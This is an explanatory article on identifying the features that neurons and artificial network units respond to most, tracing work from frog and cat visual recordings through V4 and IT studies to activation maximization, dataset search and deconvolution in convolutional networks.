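# Identifying visual features from maximally activating images in brains and neural networks

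## What a preferred image is and what it is meant to show

Researchers who study vision in animals and machines often describe a small part of a visual system by its preferred image, which is any image that makes that part respond at or near its maximum. A nerve cell in a cat's brain, for example, may fire fastest when a bar of light at a particular angle falls on a particular patch of the retina. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes an element in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-classification network, whose output is highest for pictures of wheels. A person may have drawn the preferred image, a program may have picked it from a photograph collection, or an optimisation procedure may have produced it pixel by pixel. Researchers tend to name the cell or network element after the image, so both fields have edge detectors, curve detectors and dog-head detectors. How far such a name can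 be trusted depends on what problem researchers are using the image to solve.

### Units, receptive fields and tuning curves

Brains and artificial networks can be described in the same way because in both, the unit under study turns an image into a single number, its activation. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its activation is its firing rate. Most studies of object vision count the spikes over some tens or hundreds of milliseconds after an image appears, as DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) explain in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* The count varies when the same image is shown again, so "the response" means an average over repeats. Counting spikes discards their fine timing, but this loss seems small in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-vision pathway, where timing adds no significant information about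 which object an animal is viewing.

A standard unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function (Ng, 2011, *Sparse autoencoder*, lecture notes). The output is called the activation, and it is always the same for the same image.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. The term also covers the pattern within that region. In 233 of the 303 cortical cells they studied, the field had excitatory areas, where light raised the firing rate, next to inhibitory areas, where light suppressed it. Hubel and Wiesel called these cells "simple", because a map made with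 small spots of light usually predicted roughly how the cell would respond to other shapes. When a field had just one area of each kind, the best stationary stimulus was an "edge", their term for a bright area meeting a dark one, placed exactly along the border between the field's two areas. They called the other 70 cells "complex", because no map of spots predicted their behaviour. One such cell did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a thin horizontal slit of light almost anywhere in its field.

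For a network unit, the receptive field is the patch of pixels whose values can change its activation.

A tuning curve plots a unit's average response as an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the tilt of a bar. It is often bell-shaped, with the preferred stimulus at the peak. Butts and Goldman (2006) showed in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* that whether a neuron is most informative at its peak depends on noise. The curve is flat at the peak, so a small change in the stimulus barely alters the firing rate there, while the same change alters it much more on the slopes. For a model neuron with little noise, they calculated that the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak. Real neurons with average firing rates in the primary visual cortex fell into the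 noisy group, which gives some support to labeling cells by their peaks.

### The visual pathway and the convolutional network

Signals from the retina travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and then through the cortical areas V1 (primary visual cortex), V2, V4 and IT (inferotemporal cortex), in that order. Each cortical area begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and activity specific to the image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, according to DiCarlo and colleagues.

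Preferred stimuli change along the visual pathway. Receptive fields in the retina and thalamus have a centre surrounded by an opposing ring. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes a progression from there to short oriented lines in V1 and whole objects or faces at the front of IT. Receptive fields also widen. Three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite put the average IT field at 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2).

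Most IT neurons respond to many different objects, and DiCarlo and colleagues say that IT is not a set of object detectors, although this progression makes it sound like one. They give the example of a neuron tested with 213 object images. A chair drove it best, but about a tenth of the images drove it strongly, and those images had no obvious feature in common.

A convolutional network has a loosely similar plan. The image enters as a grid of pixel values. The network slides a filter, which is a much smaller grid of weights, across the image and computes the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. A rectifier then sets negative sums to zero. The resulting grid of activations, called a channel, shows where the image matches the filter. Each position in the channel counts as one neuron, and all the neurons in a channel share the same weights. A layer consists of many channels.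 Filters in the next layer take input from all of these channels, and each covers several neighbouring positions, so receptive fields grow with depth here as well. The last layers turn the activations into a score for each class of object. Training on labelled photographs sets the filters' weights.

*Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers of InceptionV1. The network's preferred images show edges and simple textures for early channels, more elaborate textures and patterns for later channels, and objects or parts of objects for the last convolutional layers. The unit of study can be a neuron or a whole channel. A channel's activation is the sum or average over all positions.

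The likeness to the brain has limits. Cortical areas also send signals back to earlier areas, and InceptionV1 has no such connections.

### The preferred image as a maximum

Both fields pose the search for a preferred image as the same problem:

x∗ = argmax f(x), over all x in X

Here x is an image written as a list of pixel values, f(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and X is the set of images that the researcher permits. "Argmax" means the image at which f is highest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated the problem in this form for network units and called it "activation maximization". DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, stated it for living neurons, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the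 same formula to vision transformers, a newer kind of network. For an artificial network, the researcher has f as a formula and can compute which small change to the image would raise it (gradient ascent). For a living neuron, f depends on circuitry that the experimenter mostly does not know, and the only way to evaluate it is to show an image and count spikes.

The preferred image depends on the set X as well as on f. If X is a collection of photographs, the solution is a top dataset image. If X includes every possible arrangement of pixels, it needs some limit, because many neurons fire faster as contrast rises and the search would keep increasing contrast indefinitely. One common limit confines each pixel to a range, as a screen does. Another fixes the image's total energy, the sum of its squared pixel values. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem about layered networks in which no layer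 has more units than the layer before it, each unit's output always rises with its total input, and the weights are not degenerate. In such a network f has no peak in the interior of X, so the best image always lies on the boundary, and the researcher's choice of limit helps determine what it looks like.

There may also be no single best image. If a neuron is tuned to one property and indifferent to another, stimuli that differ only in the second property drive it equally well. If the neuron's response surface is saddle-shaped, the same stimulus can look like a peak or a valley depending on which property the experimenter varies. And with a living neuron, nobody can prove that the best stimulus found so far is the best possible.

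A unit's responses to images close to its preferred image can be more informative than the preferred image itself. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* compares trained units with units that have random weights, and some of the random units also have neat striped patterns as their preferred images. The two groups differ in which changes to the preferred image leave the response nearly the same. For most trained units these changes are of a clean, recognisable kind, while for random units they often have no clear pattern.

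### A linear unit prefers its own weights

For a linear unit, the preferred image shows the whole computation except for the overall scale of the weights. The unit's activation is the weighted sum of the image's pixels, f(x) = w·x. This sum equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. If only images of length 1 are allowed, meaning that their squared pixel values add up to 1, both lengths are fixed. The sum is then largest when the angle is zero and x points the same way as w. The preferred image is therefore the weight pattern itself, scaled to length 1.

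For example, let w = (1, −1) for an image of two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey so that positive values are lighter and negative values are darker.

| Image | Left pixel | Right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Left bright, right grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left bright, right dark | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Left dark, right bright | −0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

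The winning image is an edge, with bright beside dark, and has the same layout as the simple cells with one excitatory and one inhibitory area. A bias doesn't change the winner, because it adds the same amount to every activation. A rectifier doesn't change it either, because it turns the −1.41 into 0 but keeps the order of the positive values. Ng trained 100 units of this kind on patches of 10 by 10 pixels and displayed their rescaled weights as images, which required no search. The images showed edges at various positions and tilts.

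Even here, the preferred image depends on the limit placed on the image. With w = (2, −1), the best image of length 1 is (0.89, −0.45), which is proportional to the weights. If each pixel must instead lie between −1 and 1, the best image is (1, −1), which preserves the signs of the weights but not their relative sizes.

Stacking purely linear units changes little, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Rectifying the units' outputs breaks this equivalence. Suppose unit A computes the positive part of left minus right, unit B computes the positive part of right minus left, and unit C adds A and B. C's activation is then the size of the brightness difference, whichever pixel is brighter. It has two preferred images, bright-dark and dark-bright, and each gives 1.41. Adding the weight patterns of C's inputs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), does not recover either image, because the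 sum is (0, 0), a uniform grey to which C does not respond. Mapping C with spots also fails. A bright spot on either pixel alone gives an activation of 1, so the map would show two excitatory pixels and predict a strong response to lighting both, but the true response is zero. Hubel and Wiesel encountered the same kind of failure with their complex cells.

Before 2009, researchers visualized deeper units by adding up the patterns of the earlier units most strongly connected to them. Erhan and colleagues objected that this ignores the weaker connections and bypasses the nonlinearities, though they granted that the sum points in roughly the right direction while the earlier units respond almost linearly. A unit deep in InceptionV1 sits above many layers of rectifiers, and which of them pass a signal depends on the image. The unit in effect applies different pixel weights to different images,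 so it has no single set of weights that a picture could copy.

### What drives a unit, how it computes, and what its output is for

For a linear unit, the preferred image determines the computation up to a scale factor and a bias, but this is not true of unit C. A researcher can discover that a brightness difference drives C by presenting images and recording activations. To find out that C computes its response by summing two rectified units of opposite preference, the researcher has to examine those units and the weights that connect them to C. C's responses also don't reveal how later units use its output. One later unit might have a positive weight on C's output and become more active when there is contrast, while another might have a negative weight and become inactive, and C would respond to every possible image in the same way in either case. To learn how C is used, a researcher has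 to follow its outgoing connections (its projective field) or change its activation and observe the effect on later units.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that neuroscientists learned over decades to distinguish such matters, and that researchers studying the inner workings of artificial networks are now repeating that process. One of their examples is about whether the brain uses the information an analyst can decode from it. An analyst can decode the category of the object a person is viewing from activity in broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. They add that interventions also need interpreting. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.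 The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor measure of what the region itself contributes.

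## Finding preferred stimuli by hand in the visual system

For decades, researchers looking for a living neuron's preferred stimulus chose each stimulus by hand from whatever they could project on a screen, cut out of paper or move in front of an eye. Edge detectors, face cells and many other familiar kinds of visual neuron got their names from these experiments.

### One cell, many stimuli

The researcher first lowers an electrode, a finely sharpened wire insulated almost to the tip, through the brain until the spikes of one cell stand out from the background. A loudspeaker plays the signal so that the researcher can hear a strong response immediately. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) used anaesthetised cats and paralysed the eye muscles with a drug, so that each point on the screen always fell on the same point of the retina.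 They shone a small spot of light on one place after another and marked on a sheet of paper where it raised the firing rate and where it lowered it.

Hubel and Wiesel used the map to choose what to try next. In one cell, a 1-degree spot in the middle of the field produced a weak response, and an 8-degree spot covering the whole field produced none. A vertical slit of light, 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long, produced a strong response because it filled the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory areas on both sides. A horizontal slit of the same size produced no response. Some cells responded too weakly to spots to be mapped, so Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and tilt of the stimulus until they found an effective one. They recorded from several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each of which they studied for 2 to 9 hours.

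A stimulus that excites a cell has many properties, and most of them may be irrelevant to the response. A black disc moving past a frog, for example, has a size, a darkness, a curved border and a speed. When Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from the frog's optic nerve (*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, 1959), they therefore first looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity in a fibre. They then looked for the aspect of it that mattered, by checking that changes in everything else made little difference.

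### Flies, bugs and the frog's retina

Keffer Hartline began this line of work in 1938, when he introduced the term "receptive field" in a study of the frog's retinal ganglion cells, the output neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. Using small spots of light, he found three kinds of cell: ON cells fired when the spot appeared, OFF cells fired when it disappeared, and ON-OFF cells fired briefly both times.

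In *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, Barlow (1953) added a second spot. In OFF cells, dimming the outer part of the field added to the effect of dimming the centre. In ON-OFF cells, a light in the far periphery weakened the response to a light in the centre, so these cells responded to differences in brightness within the field. They were also very sensitive to movement, and their fields were about the size a fly appears at a frog's striking distance. Barlow concluded that they "act as fly detectors" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Feature detection (nervous system)*).

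Lettvin and colleagues thought that spots of light were a poor choice of stimulus. They compared the frog's eye to a man who reports the clouds to a weather station in code. Nobody could learn his vocabulary by flashing lights at him. They tried to show frogs as wide a range of things as they could, including things a frog would eat or flee from and geometrical figures. They used magnets to move objects across the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere that the frog faced. Almost all the fibres fell into four groups.

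| Group | Approximate width of field | What makes the fibre fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detector | 2° | A sharp edge that moves into the field, and goes on firing it if it stops there |
| Net convexity detector | 7° | A small dark object with a curved or pointed border |
| Moving-edge detector | 12° | Any distinct edge, but only while it moves |
| Net dimming detector | 15° | A fall in brightness |

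The second step can take a lot of work, as the convexity detectors show. The fibre did not respond when a dark square 8 degrees wide moved through the field with a straight side leading, but it did when a corner led. It responded most to objects about half as wide as the field. A disc whose border faded into the background had much less effect than a paler one with a sharp border. Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph produced a strong response, but the same object had no effect when it was fixed to the photograph and moved with it.

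They named each group after the quality that excited it most, and were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". These fibres also fire for black discs and the corners of squares, so the word "bug" adds a guess about what the signal is for in the life of a frog. The guess is reasonable, since a frog will starve among dead flies but snaps at almost any small moving thing, though it is a claim about the frog's behaviour and not the fibre's response. Barlow, using different stimuli, had given the name "fly detectors" to a different kind of cell, the ON-OFF cells. These turned out to be the moving-edge detectors, which fire for an edge of almost any length.

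The reception was mixed. Barlow recalled that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of it at first (*Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, 1969). By 1964 Barlow and two colleagues largely agreed with the ideas but wrote that they did "not feel happy with the names" (reprinted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

### The edge of a glass slide

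Hubel and Wiesel first tested cells in the cat's cortex with spots and rings of light, because Stephen Kuffler, in whose laboratory they worked, had shown that the cat's ganglion cells respond well to them. The cortical cells hardly responded. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that after about a month, they had spent three or four hours on one cell without success when it suddenly fired at a very high rate as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot into their projecting instrument. The edge of the slide, not the dot, had caused the response. It cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell fired when this dark line had a particular tilt.

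They studied the cell for about nine hours. In a second account, published in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Hubel adds that the cell did not respond to lines tilted more than about 30 degrees from the best angle. He also objects to the common description of the discovery as an accident. In his view, they found the effect because they gave each cell enough time and worked loosely enough for something unplanned to happen.

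From such recordings came three descriptions of cortical cells, which rest on how the cells respond:

- A *simple cell* has straight, parallel borders between its excitatory and inhibitory areas. Light adds up within an area and cancels between areas. A line at the best tilt works in one position, and the response drops sharply if the line shifts sideways. A line at right angles to the best tilt has no effect anywhere in the field.
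- A *complex cell* also responds to a line or edge at a particular tilt, but the response is about the same wherever in the field the line falls. It usually fires most when the line sweeps across the field, and about half of these cells fire much more for one direction of movement than for the opposite one.
- An *end-stopped cell* responds best to a line of limited length. As the line grows beyond that length, at one end or both, the response falls, and in some cells it disappears.

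Hubel and Wiesel first described end-stopped cells in 1965, in two visual areas next to the primary visual cortex. They called them "hypercomplex" because they believed the cells came after simple and complex cells in a series of connections. Dreher later found end-stopped cells that otherwise resembled simple cells. Hubel then preferred the terms "simple end-stopped" and "complex end-stopped", which describe only the response. He estimated that end-stopped cells make up perhaps 10 to 20% of the primary visual cortex in cats and monkeys. In *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (1968), Hubel and Wiesel found the same three classes in macaques and spider monkeys, with smaller fields and sharper tuning for tilt than in cats.

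The classes are less clearly separated than they seem from the counts. In their 1962 study, Hubel and Wiesel tested about half of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and did not fully map their receptive fields. They acknowledged that some of these cells might have shown complex properties on further study.

Complex cells also varied a good deal. One had a field 16 degrees long and fired when a vertical edge appeared anywhere along it with the bright side on the left. With the bright side on the right, it fired only when the light went off. Narrow and wide slits had little or no effect on it, perhaps because the two edges of a slit cancelled each other. Another cell responded at most weakly to anything Hubel and Wiesel projected on the screen, but it fired vigorously when they held a strip of black tape horizontally against the bright screen. The projected stimuli probably failed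 because a projector scatters light and so cannot make a narrow bar truly black.

### Curvature at a place on the outline

Bars and edges are much less effective further along the pathway. In 1999 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor tested 152 cells in V4, a middle stage, in two awake macaques. They used angles and curves that varied systematically in sharpness and in the direction they pointed. Most of the cells responded better to these than to straight edges or bars, and about a third were systematically tuned to them. Convex features, which bulge outwards, were effective more often than concave ones.

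Showing a curve on its own cannot test whether its place in a larger shape matters, so Pasupathy and Connor built whole silhouettes for a second experiment, published in 2001. They combined convex and concave pieces of outline into 51 closed shapes and rotated most of them to several angles, giving 366 stimuli. They recorded the responses of 109 V4 cells to these stimuli. For the analysis, they described each piece of outline by its curvature, from sharply concave through straight to sharply convex, and by its direction from the centre of the shape.

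Many cells had a single peak of tuning on these two scales. Such a cell might respond to nearly every shape with a sharp point at its lower left, but only weakly to shapes with the same point at the upper right. "Curve detector" would be an incomplete name for this cell, because its response also depends on where the curve lies on the object. Including the curvature of the neighbouring pieces of outline improved the predictions further.

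Unlike in the frog and cat work, the researchers in this experiment chose the stimuli in advance and showed all of them to every cell. They could therefore report how a cell responded to hundreds of shapes it did not prefer, and compare one cell with another. Because every stimulus was a flat silhouette, the experiment could reveal tuning for outlines but not for texture or shading.

### Hands, faces and simplified objects

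Charles Gross and colleagues recorded from IT in the 1960s. They too started with bars, edges and spots, and one cell responded to none of them. When a researcher waved a hand in front of the screen, the cell fired vigorously. The team spent the next 12 hours testing paper cut-outs on it. No simple physical measure explained why some cut-outs worked better than others, but the more a cut-out looked to the researchers like the shadow of a monkey's hand, the more strongly the cell responded.

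Gross's group later found cells selective for faces. In 1984 Robert Desimone, Gross and colleagues reported a broader survey of IT, in which they tested cells with simple bars and edges as well as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Many cells responded to almost everything, but a small number responded selectively to hands or to faces. Scrambling a face usually weakened or abolished a face cell's response even though all the parts were still present, which is evidence that their arrangement matters.

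Most IT cells are harder to name, because an effective object has so many properties that could be responsible. In the early 1990s Keiji Tanaka and colleagues introduced a procedure for finding out which ones are, known as the reduction method:

1. Show an anaesthetised monkey dozens of objects, such as models of animals and plants, and note which one drives the cell most.
2. Put an image of that object on a screen.
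3. Simplify the image in one respect, for example by removing the colour, the texture or a part, or by replacing a part with a plain geometrical shape.
4. If the response stays as strong, keep the simpler image and simplify it again. If the response falls, put back what was taken away and try something else.
5. Stop when every further simplification lowers the response.

The last image is the cell's "critical feature". One cell responded best to a toy tiger's head seen from above, and its critical feature was a white square and two black rectangles. Another responded best to a water bottle, and its critical feature was an upright ellipse with a bar projecting downwards from it. Without the reduction, researchers might have concluded that these cells were selective for tigers and bottles.

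Tanaka found that most cells at the front of IT needed moderately complex features to activate them, often a shape combined with a colour or a texture. These features were more complex than a bar but too simple to identify an object, since many objects contain something like a square with two dark patches. He concluded that the brain must represent an object by the joint activity of several such cells.

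### Single neurons that respond to one person

The most specific responses come from beyond IT, in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there to find the source of seizures in people with severe epilepsy, and the patients can look at pictures while the electrodes are in place. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on 993 units in eight patients. About a third were single neurons, and the rest were small clusters of neurons whose signals could not be separated. In each experiment, they first showed the patient about 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen because the patient knew them well. They then showed several different views of whatever had produced a response.

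Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark or object. One unit fired for various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not for photographs of her with Brad Pitt, and hardly at all for other faces. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman mask and her written name. A masked face and a written name share no arrangement of pixels, so the second unit's response must depend on who the stimulus refers to. This makes "preferred image" a slightly misleading term for such a cell.

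### The neuron doctrine and the population code

Long before these human recordings, Barlow had turned the findings in frogs, cats and monkeys into a general theory. His 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* sets out five "dogmas", a word he chose for statements he admitted were speculative. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints them. In brief:

1. To understand what the nervous system does, one should study the interactions between individual cells, and not anything larger or smaller.
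2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few neurons out of a very large number of high-level ones, each of which stands for an event about as complex as the meaning of a word.
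5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

If this is right, knowing neurons' preferred stimuli is nearly enough to tell what an animal sees, because a list of the active high-level neurons and their trigger features would describe it. Barlow expected several "cardinal cells" to be active together, much as several words make up a sentence. He did not claim that there is one neuron per object or that a single neuron suffices for a percept.

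An obvious problem with the fifth dogma is that a firing rate depends on more than one property of the stimulus. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes for a vertical bar at full contrast, and half as many if either the contrast is halved or the bar is tilted by 20 degrees. Ten spikes could mean a half-contrast vertical bar or a full-contrast tilted one, and the cell's activity alone can't distinguish them. Now add a second cell, identical except that it responds best to a tilt of 40 degrees, and assume it is silent for a vertical bar. The two cells fire 10 and 0 spikes for the half-contrast vertical bar, but 10 and 10 for the full-contrast tilted bar, so their responses together distinguish the two.

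The core of the population-coding reply is that the information lies in the pattern of activity across many broadly tuned cells, including those far from their peaks. Butts and Goldman's calculations for neurons with little noise also support this view.

Experiments have given the reply a good deal of support. In 2002 Pasupathy and Connor weighted the preferred curvature and position of each of their 109 V4 cells by how strongly the cell responded to a given silhouette. The combined pattern had peaks at the main features of the outline, and they could approximately reconstruct the whole shape from it. In 2005 Chou Hung and colleagues trained a simple classifier on recordings from IT. About 100 randomly chosen cells were enough to identify an object and its category with good accuracy, even from spikes counted over as little as 12.5 milliseconds. Because the cells were chosen at random, the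 result did not depend on finding the one cell that prefers the object. It does not show that the rest of the brain uses IT activity in the same way as the classifier.

Quiroga and colleagues were cautious about equating the human neurons with Barlow's cardinal cells, despite their resemblance at first. They had found responses after showing each patient only about 90 pictures, which would be very unlikely if each neuron responded to just one of the many thousands of people and things that a person can recognise. In a 2008 paper, some of the same researchers estimated that each such neuron responds to between 50 and 150 different items. In a later test, the Aniston unit also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

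The two views overlap, because Barlow's few active neurons are already a small population. Evidence from the medial temporal lobe fits a sparse code roughly like the one he described. But in V4 and IT, where most cells respond to many shapes, a list of trigger features leaves out much of what the cells' joint activity conveys. David Marr raised a different objection, which Information Philosopher also reprints. He thought even a complete account of what cells do would not explain vision, because it omits the problem the cells are solving.

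### The stimuli nobody tried

All of these findings depend on which stimuli the researcher thought to show. Before Hubel and Wiesel, Richard Jung's group in Freiburg had recorded from the visual cortex of cats while switching diffuse light on and off, and found a class of cells that did not respond. The group supposed that these cells damped down activity in the cortex and so protected it from epileptic seizures. Hubel became convinced that the silent cells were the real cortical cells, and that the responsive ones were incoming fibres from the thalamus.

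Better stimuli did not always reveal what a cell preferred. According to Hubel, two other groups missed the importance of tilt because they had built machines to scan the retina efficiently with bars of light, one making only horizontal bars and the other only vertical ones. In his own earlier work on awake cats, Hubel had found some cells that distinguished left from right movement of his hand and others that distinguished up from down, but he had not thought to try an oblique movement.

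A cell may therefore fail to respond only because the researcher hasn't tried the right stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel found cells that responded only when they stimulated both eyes together, and they sometimes needed several hours to find a cell's receptive field and its best stimulus. Even when a cell does respond, a better stimulus may exist, and researchers cannot test them all. Varying just six properties, such as position, tilt, width, length, speed and contrast, with ten values of each, gives a million combinations. Showing each for one second would take more than eleven days, while Hubel and Wiesel's longest recordings lasted nine hours. Lettvin and colleagues gave much the same reason for describing their fibres in words instead of measuring them exhaustively.

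Tanaka's reduction method makes the researcher's first guess less important, because the final stimulus need not look like anything in the starting collection. Nobody would have thought of testing a white square with two black rectangles. But the method is a local search. It moves from one image to a slightly simpler one and stops when no single step preserves the response. Unit C from the previous section, whose activation is the size of the brightness difference between two pixels, shows what this can miss. If the search starts from a bright left pixel and a dark right one, turning either pixel grey halves the activation, so the search stops immediately with "bright left, dark right" as the critical feature. It never reaches the opposite arrangement, which activates the unit equally well. The method also mostly removes parts of an image. If a cell responds moderately to the best object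 in the collection but would respond far more with some further part added, simplifying the object will not reveal that part.

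## Searching image collections for what network units respond to

Researchers can test a unit in an artificial network on hundreds of thousands of images, instead of the few hundred that fit into a neural recording session. They still have to choose the collection and interpret the images that activate the unit most. For units in the first layer, they can skip the search and look at the weights directly.

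### First-layer filters as pictures

A filter in the first convolutional layer multiplies pixel values, so its weights form a small picture. Because the filter is linear, this picture is also the image it responds to most strongly. In networks trained on photographs, most of these pictures show edges or stripes at various angles, and some show blobs of colour.

Such pictures can reveal faults in a network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) inspected a network that had set a record in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object. Its first-layer filters had very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and moved them over the image in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. The new filters were more distinctive, and the network classified images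 more accurately.

The striped filters look much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, though nobody designed them to. An explanation for the cells' fields already existed. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small patch of a photograph, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each present in some amount aᵢ. They looked for the patterns that minimise this cost:

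E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the error left when the patterns are added back together. The second term penalises spreading the activity over many patterns, with weight λ and scaling constant σ. One penalty they tried was S(x) = |x|. If λ and σ are both 1, a code that uses one pattern in the amount 1 has a penalty of 1, while a code that uses two patterns in the amount of about 0.71 each has a penalty of about 1.41, although the squared amounts have the same sum. The procedure therefore favours sparse codes, in which a few patterns out of a large set describe each patch. According to Barlow's second dogma, the brain uses this kind of code.

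Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. For each patch, their program found how much of each pattern to use to minimize the objective function. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns had become short stripes or edges, each confined to a small part of the patch. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells.

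The program learned stripes because it was trained on photographs. It learned single pixels when Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial images made of a few scattered bright pixels, and gratings when they used images made of a few overlapping gratings. Photographs are full of contours, and a single pattern shaped like a piece of contour can describe that piece. Principal components analysis, an older method that uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them didn't resemble what any known cortical cell responds to.

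This result shows that sparse coding of natural images is enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells, but it doesn't show that V1 acquires them this way. It also doesn't explain complex cells or why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement. The result doesn't apply directly to a classification network, which is trained to label images correctly rather than to produce sparse codes. But both systems learn from images in which tilted contours are common, which probably explains much of the resemblance.

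### From a ranking to a name

A second-layer filter multiplies the activations of first-layer channels, so its weights don't form a picture that a person can recognise. For this layer and all later ones, researchers search a collection:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation. For a channel, record it at every position.
2. Rank the images by their highest activation.
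3. Crop each top image to the receptive field of the position where the activation peaked.
4. Look for something that the crops share, and name the unit after it.

The third step is hard because the network's layout sets only the largest area that could affect a unit, and pixels near the border of that area may have almost no influence. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this influence. They took each unit's top images from a collection of about 200,000, covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch at roughly 5,000 positions in each image, and recorded how much the activation changed. After the last convolutional layer, receptive fields that could have been 195 pixels across were on average about 72 pixels across, so full-size crops would have had more than seven times the necessary area.

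For the fourth step, Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to name what a unit's top 60 crops had in common and to mark the crops that did not fit. Workers could submit their answers only after rejecting three added images with strongly negative scores. In each layer, about 60% of the units received a name that fitted more than three-quarters of their crops.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

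Even a tight crop contains things that don't affect the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus tried to show which parts of a crop had caused the activation by tracing each of a channel's nine strongest activations back through the network.

Zeiler and Fergus traced an activation back by first setting every other activation in its layer to zero. They then reversed the network's operations one layer at a time. Some layers use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block of positions. For these layers, they recorded where each maximum had been and put the value back there. Next, they set negative values to zero and applied the layer's filters in flipped form. Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives an image that highlights the parts of the crop that contributed to the activation.

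The pictures showed corners and combinations of edges and colours in the second layer, and textures such as mesh, as well as text, in the third. They showed dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth layer, and whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards and dogs, in the fifth. The crops for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it.

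Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square over the original photographs. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel had the largest effect on the network's classification.

A projection explains one activation in one image, and it depends on positions recorded from that image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that the procedure closely matches computing the gradient, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. The two differ at the rectifiers, where the projection ignores whether the rectifier passed the forward signal. According to *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), projections do not always work well in networks without max pooling, which have no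 recorded positions to guide the projection. That paper's alternative also blocks the backward signal wherever the rectifier blocked the forward one.

### Object detectors without object labels

A dog detector is not very surprising in a network trained to label dogs, so Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of the same design. One had learned to classify 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, and the other had learned to classify 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs with no object labels.

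The scene network had more object detectors. Of the 256 units after its last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. Another 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues said these might represent textures or parts, or might not have finished learning.

The network may have developed detectors for some objects and not others because those objects were common or because they were useful for identifying scenes. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common it was in a set of fully labelled scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most useful clue. The stronger correlation suggests that the network had learned the objects that helped it tell scenes apart.

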